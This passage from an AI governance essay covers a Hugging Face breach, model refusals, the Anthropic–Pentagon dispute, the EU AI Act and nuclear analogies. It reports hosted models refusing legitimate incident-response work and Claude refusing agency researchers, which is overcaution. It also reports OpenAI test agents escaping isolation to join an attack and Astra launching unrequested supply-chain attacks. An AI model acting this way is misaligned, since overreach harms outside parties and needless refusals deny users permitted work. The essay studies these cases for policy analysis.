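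Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the victim's side. The attackers used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded data. They then collected passwords and keys and moved through several clusters of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion.

The responders then had to understand a log of more than 17,000 actions. They wanted AI agents to rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This meant sending the models large volumes of actual attack commands. Hosted models refused much of this work, and Fortune (2026) identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

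Hugging Face replaced them with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and reported that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Because the company ran the model on its own machines, the stolen credentials and the attackers' data also stayed in-house.

Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a capable model of their own tested and ready before an attack, but added that the case was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argued more broadly that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble (SiliconANGLE, 2026). His complaint makes sense for the responders, but a model that performs these tasks for anyone would also help intruders.

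Screening customers would not have prevented the attack, because it came from the developer's own agents during its own test. The responders are the only people the safeguards are known to have stopped.

Quick approval for trusted investigators could have helped the responders, but a provider would have needed evidence from outside the request to know that a security team was legitimate.

### Is safety a property of a model?

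The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a general explanation for such failures in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that whether an output causes harm usually depends on facts the model does not have.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks people into opening a malicious link. The email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click, as many honest emails do. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the fraudster never shows to the model. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Disinformation raises the same problem, because somebody can ask for an accurate summary of news stories and add the misleading context later. They cite research that found true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times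 more than false ones did.

They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

They allow a few exceptions. Images of child sexual abuse are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so models should refuse to make them. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then corrected this after a reader pointed out that the model cannot verify whether the person consented. A developer can still sensibly refuse all requests for nudes, because this inconveniences honest users much less than refusing to write any emails would.

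The correction suggests testing any blanket refusal by how much legitimate work it would prevent, which depends largely on how narrowly the developer can define the forbidden category. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that blocking help with biological weapons would mean blocking help with biological engineering in general. They also thought that the relevant information was already online and that the hard part was the laboratory work.

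But some requests, such as those for detailed steps to make a known pathogen more transmissible, have few honest askers, and answering them could do enormous harm. A model can refuse them without information about the context. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a 2024 reply, takes a moderate position, arguing that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that rules excluding either are unhelpful.

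Models have also improved since the essay appeared. Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 weakens the claim that a model adds little to what people can find online, although outsiders can't verify much of that warning. Narayanan and Kapoor judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws. Their method compares a new model with the tools people already have, and it could lead to a different conclusion for a model like Astra.

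Another reply, made in the essay itself, is that a host can look at an account's whole history, which reveals far more than any one request. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of an honest user's requests and 10% of an attacker's. If the host blocks only the flagged requests, the attacker still gets 90% of what they ask for. If it instead reviews every account with at least five flags in 100 requests, it will review about 98% of attackers and 0.3% of honest users.

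This calculation assumes that flags occur independently and that each attacker uses a single account, but Alibaba used more than one in its distillation campaign. The method would also have flagged Hugging Face's responders almost at once, because nearly everything they sent was attack code. Reviewing an account still requires a person, or some other evidence about who the customer is.

Anthropic has used this kind of oversight. CBS News reports that the company discovered people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", then banned and reported the accounts. It could do this partly because it ran the model. Its earlier safeguards had evidently not stopped everything, since the accounts had used Claude long enough to be detected.

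Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest against relying on trained refusals, and much weaker against relying on a host that can investigate its customers. It also implies that controlling use is a different job from training the model, and that someone else could in principle do it. At present, the largest closed-model companies mostly do both.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

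In 2026 a dispute over two clauses in Anthropic's usage policy tested how far a maker can control use when the customer is a government. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using Claude since 2024. It had its own version, Claude Gov, from March 2025, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million.

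According to the district court order, Anthropic had little control over Claude Gov after supplying it to the department or its contractors. It could not change the model, shut it down or see what anyone asked it. A monitor scored requests for risk but could not block them, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy for the department was purely contractual. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

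In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace these limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include that permission.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A maker is well placed to judge reliability, much as a lift manufacturer can state the maximum load, but voters and legislators could equally claim the right to decide how AI should be used where the law has gaps.

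The department argued that military decisions belong to the government. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the same case. The institute's lawyer, Joel Thayer, accepts that a company may decline the department's business, but not that it can become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

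Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic had offered this as flexibility, but a commander might reasonably see it as having to call a software company in the middle of an operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

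Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it did not, he would name the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the department and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. A formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

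On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two laws.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Does the risk have to involve hostile intent? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, by two judges to one |
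| Latest step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing. The law she applied concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system, and she found no articulable basis to think Anthropic would. She noted that the department was free to choose another supplier. She said she was not ruling on the policy debate about how the military should use AI, Fortune reported when she issued a preliminary order in March.

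The appeals court in Washington considered whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a possible military operation would break its terms. The judges thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during active operations, whatever its maker intended. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that they thought it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

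Both incidents look less serious in the California record. The refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had confirmed to the department that he had no objection to the military operation. But the majority's underlying worry is hard to dismiss, because a customer cannot inspect a model's trained refusals in the way it can read a contract. Even in a version built for the military, the maker's views about use could affect what the model does at a bad moment. The department and its contractors test each model before they deploy it, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

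The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that this law also required malicious intent. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The government asked the full appeals court on 18 November not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear it, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law still stands, and contractors who build on Claude risk breaching their government contracts.

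Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that the department had planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a risk because its terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This complaint is broader than the dispute over the two limits that the California court described.

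Anthropic lost a customer by refusing, but its refusal probably did not prevent the uses it objected to, because the department can buy from suppliers who accept its terms. Kraakman's third condition fails here as it did when Zhipu moved from Fable to less guarded models. In October, 17 former national security officials warned that the ruling could make the problem worse. They argued in a brief, quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, that no company can keep a promise of safety if any safeguard the department dislikes "invites a supply-chain risk designation".

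### Evaluators, auditors and the White House accord

Outside checks on the makers could reduce their power over how their models are used. On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Outside evaluators have produced evidence about technical safety. In August the research organisation METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. In September Britain's AI Security Institute reported that an early version of Astra, tested with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web. Outside evaluators can run such tests only if the company allows them.

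Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to prefer outside testers for misuse as well. If a developer finds that its model can help hackers in ways it cannot prevent, it has to either release the model knowing this or hold it back, so it may prefer not to test for this.

But measuring what a model can do does not determine who should be allowed to use it. An auditor could check whether a company enforces its own usage policy, but someone still has to write the policy. The IAEA's inspectors know what they are looking for because governments agreed on what counts as a significant quantity of plutonium. AI auditors have no comparable standard for permitted use. EU law sets some duties for the companies that provide these models but leaves most usage policies to them.

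The White House accord of 29 September mainly concerns how companies supervise themselves. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed that each company would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Audited companies often pay their auditors, and a company that dislikes a finding could leave the accord without a legal penalty.

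An accord with the White House also does little when the government is the user. An auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic applied its two limits consistently, but the department objected to the limits themselves. Someone, most obviously Congress or the courts, would have had to decide whether the military should use AI for those purposes. Congress has not settled the question, and neither court ruled on it.

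Narayanan and Kapoor propose a more modest rule that would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, whether or not they made the model. This would suit a market in which cloud companies run other developers' models, and it would let a regulator oversee hosts without regulating how developers train their models. The rule would also create a record of how well monitoring works, which the essay found largely missing in 2024. It would not cover people who run a model for themselves, and under Claude Gov the military was close to being such a user.

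## The EU AI Act and rules written around intended purpose

In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an Artificial Intelligence Act that regulated AI systems according to their purpose. The proposal had no rules for models that can serve many purposes, but the law the EU adopted in 2024 has a chapter on them.

### A law borrowed from product safety

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traced much of the proposal's wording to a 2008 decision on product safety. The EU takes the same approach to lifts, toys and medical devices. Because the manufacturer knows the design best, it checks its own product against the legal requirements, attaches a CE mark and may then sell the product anywhere in the EU.

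To apply this to software, the Commission needed to know what each product was for. It relied on the "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The purpose determined the level of risk:

| Risk | Examples | Consequence |
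|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring by public authorities; live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions | Banned |
| High | Systems that rank job applicants, mark exams or assess asylum claims; safety parts of lifts and toys | Risk management, data checks, documentation and human oversight |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI |
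| Minimal | Most other systems | Voluntary codes |

The Commission expected high-risk systems to make up no more than 5% to 15% of all AI applications, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*.

Rules written around intended purpose suit a program built to rank job applicants. Its maker describes what it does in the brochure, the authorities can look up the rules that apply, and the maker can test it on job applications.

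But the scheme lets the provider state its own product's intended purpose. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that the ban on manipulative systems depended on intent, and that few vendors would admit to intending manipulation. A vendor could also sell a general-purpose system and leave the customer to reconfigure it for manipulation.

### Where general-purpose models broke the scheme

Suppose a recruitment firm builds a tool for ranking applicants on a language model that it rents from a large AI company. The 2021 scheme runs into trouble at each step:

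1. The AI company has to state the model's intended purpose. Its customers write code, translate letters and plan holidays with the same model. As *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) points out, such systems have no particular purpose, although purpose was one of the foundations of the draft.
2. The AI company has to assess the risks of that purpose. It doesn't know that the recruitment firm exists, so it would have to prepare for every high-risk use on the list or forbid them all.
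3. The recruitment firm gives the model a purpose, which makes its tool high-risk. The firm now has to show that the training data were relevant and representative, and to document how the system was developed. Only the AI company has that information.
4. The recruitment firm tests the tool and puts it on sale. The AI company may later update the model, and the firm cannot inspect what has changed.

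In ordinary product law, the manufacturer that knows the design also chooses the purpose. Here the AI company knows the design, but the recruitment firm chooses the purpose. *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), a draft from the negotiations, referred to the "downstream operator's lack of control" over development and the resulting imbalance of power.

A lift manufacturer that buys its cables from another firm faces a mild version of this problem, because a cable has one job and a tested breaking load. Nobody can give a language model a single rating that covers ranking applicants, marking exams and assessing asylum claims. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* similarly argues that each of a model's many potential uses carries its own risks.

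### The amendments

The Council and the European Parliament both had to agree to the law. They tried several ways of dividing the duties.

| Date | Proposal | Duties of a general-purpose model's maker |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Council presidency | None |
| December 2022 | Council's common position | Some of the high-risk requirements, in a form to be decided later |
| June 2023 | Parliament | Duties that apply before anyone builds a product on the model |
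| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct, with no penalties at first |
| Late November 2023 | Council presidency | Documentation for all, and more for models trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 2024 | Final Act | Documentation for most, and more for models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP |

The first amendment kept the original approach of tying duties to intended purpose. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) stated that general-purpose systems had no intended purpose, so selling or using one would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. The duties would fall on whoever later gave the system a high-risk purpose. This left the recruitment firm with obligations it could not meet.

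The Council's position a year later reversed this. According to a Council of the EU press release (2022), after a consultation and an impact assessment, certain high-risk requirements would also apply to general-purpose systems that could become part of high-risk ones. BusinessEurope, a lobby group for employers, objected that broad regulation of such systems "defies the logic of the risk-based approach".

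The Council adopted this position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Parliament then went further up the supply chain and proposed duties for makers of "foundation models", which it defined as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks (Inside Privacy, *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, 2023).

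The talks nearly broke down over whether to regulate foundation models. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, recounts that Germany, France and Italy turned against the idea on 9 November 2023, under pressure from their own AI companies. Parliament's representatives reportedly walked out of a meeting two hours early. The Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) reports that the three governments then argued in a joint paper that the danger came from how people applied AI, not from the technology.

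The compromise in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) put general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which a new AI Office in the Commission would enforce. It would have identified the models with the greatest risks by two thresholds, training with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The final text lowered the first threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP and kept the second only as one of several criteria that the Commission may consider.

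### Documentation and systemic risk

The final Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them, give companies that build on them the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It exempts freely licensed open-weight models from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

A maker whose model poses systemic risk must also test it (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. *Article 51, EU AI Act* presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", the main ground for classifying it as a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The maker must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

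The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and that training a model of that size cost tens of millions of euros. A company can count the operations used in training without predicting what anyone will do with the model, which solves the first two problems in the recruitment example. But efficiency gains keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, so the Commission has the power to change the threshold.

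The duty to share information only partly solves the third problem. The recruitment firm gets a description of the model but not its training data or weights, so it still has to rely on what the AI company tells it.

The chapter also makes AI companies partly responsible for use governance. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the large-scale risks that makers of the most advanced models must address. Loss of control is a matter of technical safety, but others, such as cyber offence and harm from biological weapons, depend largely on what users want to do. A company that has to reduce these risks will have to refuse some customers, though the Act does not specify which.

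### What is in force

The duties on model makers began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first formal requests for information soon followed. Mätzler, who represents model makers before regulators, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and writes that the Office had been very cooperative until then. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries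 of their training data. These requests are early steps in supervision and do not mean that a company has broken the law.

When a journalist asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that AI companies should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

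A recall would work well against a hosted model, but it could not remove published weights from other people's computers.

Meanwhile the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, the largest part of the original proposal. They will apply to systems on the list of sensitive uses from 2 December 2027, and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The recruitment firm therefore has another year before its duties begin, while the company that made its model is already under supervision. The EU delayed the rules partly because technical standards were not ready, so the delay doesn't show that rules on uses cannot work. Its bans on particular uses have applied since February 2025.

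A newer ban in the Act, which applies from 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, whatever purpose the provider claims. In January the Commission had opened an investigation into X under another law, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform in connection with its Grok tool. Grok is a general-purpose assistant, so a rule based on its stated purpose would have been easy to avoid.

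The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have settled Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense even if the dispute had happened in Europe.

### Regulating uses or regulating models

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argues in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that the law should govern how people use AI rather than the models themselves. He compares AI models to computers and pens, whose makers cannot guarantee that nobody will do harm with them. If the law required such a guarantee for models, he argues, developers could meet it only by keeping the full model to themselves. A few companies and governments would then hold a powerful technology that everyone else could reach only through limited products. Howard thinks this concentration of power could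 be more dangerous than wide access.

The American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has since made a similar argument in Washington, that governments should punish harmful uses and leave the development of models largely alone. The firm invests in AI start-ups, which would find rules on development expensive, but its argument can be considered on its merits. Laws against fraud or discrimination in hiring already apply whatever tool the offender used, and a court can judge what a person did more easily than a regulator can predict what a model might do.

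Howard's objection is strongest against proposals to require a license for training or releasing a model. The EU chapter requires no such license, though the power to withdraw a model comes closer to what he feared.

One reason to regulate models is that their makers can address some risks that others can't. Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models*, written during the 2023 negotiations, accepted that some risks depend on context and belong with whoever builds the application. It argued that other risks can "best — or only" be addressed by the original developers. If a model has picked up a bias from its training data, its maker can correct it once, whereas each customer would have to discover it separately. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, made a broader case when enforcement began in August 2026, warning that the most advanced models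 "create risks on an entirely new scale".

Much of the disagreement is over whether punishment after the event is enough. It often is for a biased hiring tool, since the firm still exists and the applicants can sue, but it would be little help after somebody had used a model to start an epidemic.

The Hugging Face break-in is harder to explain for those who favor regulating uses, because OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an internal test. No customer had chosen a harmful use, and there was no product whose purpose a regulator could have examined. If the models were still unreleased, the EU Act's chapter on models may not have covered the test either, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market.

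In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose a third approach, which is to regulate the companies that develop the most advanced AI, identified by something like their spending on research and development. Such rules could cover dangerous activity inside a laboratory before it releases a model.

### American state laws

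California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, partly follows this approach. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds as amended. Illinois now has a law on frontier developers too.

| | EU | California | New York |
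|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Over 10²⁵ FLOP for the heaviest duties | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Annual revenue | No threshold | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Over $500 million |
| Reporting a serious safety incident | Without undue delay | Normally within 15 days | Within 72 hours |

A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would face the EU's heaviest duties but fall below the threshold in California and New York. The version of New York's bill that legislators passed in June 2025 also covered some models distilled from larger ones, so a developer could not avoid the law by training a cheaper copy.

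The revenue test spares small companies some of the cost of compliance, but revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A start-up with $50 million in revenue could train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and publish its weights. In California it would have to publish a report on the model and tell the state about serious incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework, as a larger company with the same model would.

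## Arguments over which technology AI resembles

The EU modelled its AI Act on product safety law. Many other proposals for governing AI also start from some older technology, and the choice of technology affects what they recommend. Someone who thinks AI is like uranium will want inspectors and export controls. Someone who thinks it is like a car will want standards for the maker and laws for the driver, while someone who thinks it is like a cipher will expect that attempts to prevent copying will fail. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, mentions more than fifty things that analysts have compared AI to, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, and finds that the comparison to nuclear weapons has prevailed.

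### An international agency for AI

Sam Altman wants something like the IAEA for AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also held up the agency as a guide, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), which argues against the idea. A candidate for UN secretary-general made a similar call in September 2026, as Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported.

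Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, turned the suggestion into a detailed plan. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes four institutions for the largest AI models:

1. National regulators would require developers to give notice of very large training runs, and later perhaps to get approval for them.
2. An International AI Agency would set common standards, check that countries followed them, and help countries share the benefits of AI.
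3. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts nuclear exports in a similar way.
4. The United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs together.

Belfield thinks chips are in some ways a better chokepoint than fissile material. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A registry of the best chips could begin with reports from six companies and would cover only about 1 in 400,000 of the world's chips. But although AI chips have few manufacturers, far more organisations own them than own plutonium.

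He also answers three common objections. The first is that governments do not agree on the danger, and he replies that testing new models will produce evidence about it. The second is that software is intangible. He replies that training a model is a physical process, and estimates that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's and draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. The third is that the IAEA has failed, which he rejects. The agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to it. Membership does not guarantee inspections, however, as Iran has shown since June 2025.

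The plan depends on AI progress continuing to need more compute. Belfield says his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if, for example, developers found significantly better algorithms, and developers have been finding better ones every year.

He also expects the agency to begin without China, because of American fears of espionage and Chinese anger at the chip controls. The IAEA includes rivals, and an agency of American allies would do less to reassure either side. Belfield replies that the chip controls already exist, and that his agreement would at least give China a way to get chips again. China might not see the agreement that way. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve an American lead, and China has read recent calls for an AI slowdown similarly, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History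 of Nuclear Weapons*.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, draws on nuclear strategy, as summarised in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither could gain by attacking. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a version for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence alone, its rivals could attack its AI infrastructure, and the prospect of an attack might deter it from trying. They also want to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors by securing chips and model weights, and to use AI to make the United States more competitive.

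This kind of deterrence needs no treaty or inspectors, and the data centres that train the largest models are hard to hide. But nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack that everyone would recognise. With AI, a government would have to decide during a training run whether the developer was seeking dominance or building an ordinary commercial product. Destroying the data centre would also not remove the model if the developer had already copied the weights elsewhere. The bombing of Iran's nuclear plants is a discouraging precedent because it damaged them but left inspectors unable to say where the enriched uranium was.

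### Breadth, inputs and gradual advantage

AI Frontiers argues that nuclear non-proliferation is the wrong model for AI because AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, has no scarce input like plutonium, and gains strategic value gradually. These three differences do not affect the case for controlling compute equally.

Nuclear technology has one use, weapons, that dominates world politics, whereas most uses of AI are commercial. Rules designed for weapons would therefore mostly burden ordinary business. This breadth of use is a serious objection to any plan that requires inspectors to judge what a model is for. It is a weaker objection to a limit on compute, which a regulator can apply without knowing what the chips are doing, though breadth also makes such a limit a greater burden on ordinary business.

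The article also compares AI that helps someone build a weapon to a physics PhD, which can help too but isn't regulated like a weapon. That comparison was more persuasive when the article appeared in June 2025 than it was a year later, after Anthropic warned about Mythos 5 without safeguards. The comparison is also weaker because an AI model, unlike a physicist, can be copied.

The article describes nuclear input controls as essentially an export cartel, which works only while outsiders cannot get the goods elsewhere. It expects China to learn to make good chips, and points to smuggling and to algorithms that need less compute. All of this has happened to some degree, but the delays at Z.AI and Moonshot suggest that withholding chips still slows developers. The article accepts that export controls buy time before competitors catch up. Fissile material cannot be withheld completely either,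 as Pakistan and North Korea showed.

A more damaging argument in the article is that businesses, criminals and armies have much less reason to want the best chips if a downloadable model can do most of what they need. Open-weight models trailed the leading models by only months in mid-2026, and chip controls do little to stop someone from running a few copies.

The third difference is that a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even a crude one changes how other states treat that state, whereas AI, like electricity or the combustion engine, becomes more valuable as it improves. The article counts this against the nuclear model, but it arguably strengthens the case for controlling compute. A few kilograms of missing plutonium may be enough for a bomb, but nobody can train a leading model on eight smuggled chips, and a company with 1,000 chips is still far behind one with 100,000.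 Controls on chips can therefore preserve most of a lead even if some chips are smuggled.

This reply does not cover specific dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, against which a lead over other countries gives no protection. AI Frontiers also grants that superintelligence might give its first builder a lasting advantage, though it calls the concept ambiguous and unproven.

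### Cars, aircraft and medicines

The article instead favours governing AI through bodies like those that already set standards for medicines, civil aviation and telecommunications. It argues that existing institutions cover almost every area where AI might be used, from consumer products to bank loans. Cars are the most familiar example of this approach, with standards for manufacturers and traffic laws for drivers. In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that AI models would soon be like cars or aeroplanes, very useful machines that could kill people if badly designed or misused. He wanted new models to pass safety tests before release.

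The comparison with cars has practical advantages. A country can test products and punish reckless users without waiting for its rivals to agree, and American road deaths per mile have fallen for a century, partly because of rules like these.

Even some researchers who draw on nuclear history recommend something similar, because they are thinking of reactors rather than bombs. Hatz reports a recommendation that developers should have to show that their activities keep certain risks below preset limits, as nuclear operators do. Others call for a single regulator with technical expertise, and for developers to decide beforehand which events they must report as incidents.

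The comparison with cars suits finished AI products better than the models inside them. The federal brake test works because every driver needs to stop, but one model may drive a vehicle, write a contract and advise a patient, and no single job matters as much to all its users. A product built on a model often does have such a job. If a company puts a language model in a car, regulators can test how the car drives, whatever else the model can do. The comparison also depends on misuse happening where the police can see it, as on a public road, whereas people can run a downloaded model at home.

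Medicines are a slightly better analogy for general-purpose models than cars are. American regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, but doctors may prescribe it for others. A licensed professional who knows the patient therefore controls those further uses. Most people use AI without such an intermediary, although OpenAI and Anthropic now vet the customers who want access to their models' strongest hacking abilities.

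### Open weights and the 1990s

Model weights, like the source code of a cipher, are information that anyone can copy. On this view, a ban on publishing them would repeat the export rules of the 1990s, which failed to keep strong encryption from determined users, helped foreign competitors and left security holes that lasted for years. Vermeer draws this lesson in his comparison for RAND, and advises policymakers to be wary of measures that depend substantially on controlling the distribution of software or model weights, and of policies that set national security against economic strength. He expects that governments might have as much trouble with open-source models as they had with open-source encryption, even if the models create notable security risks.

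*The Path of Most Resistance*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that strategists should see highly capable AI as an information technology and study how states succeeded or failed in controlling earlier ones. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI to nuclear technology in the size of its risks but not in how it spreads. Because AI spreads much faster, he thinks traditional treaties may be too slow.

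The main reply is that encryption never needed much hardware, whereas the largest published models do. Vermeer understates this difference by listing dependence on computing hardware as a similarity between AI and encryption. He does recognise that hardware matters, since he says physical controls may stop working if people can eventually create dangerous models on general-purpose computers. Because smaller models keep improving, the reply is stronger for this year's best model than for last year's.

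Controls on encryption and on AI weights also do different kinds of damage. Export rules weakened the ciphers that ordinary people relied on. A ban on publishing weights would not make anyone's existing software less secure, but it would deny defenders a tool like the one Hugging Face's responders used. Vermeer thinks the national security risks of encryption were probably smaller than those people now attribute to AI. Larger risks give governments more reason to attempt control, but they don't make published files easier to recall.

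### Vermeer's four technologies

Vermeer does not choose a single comparison. He looks at four technologies and lists the characteristics that he considers most relevant to governing them.

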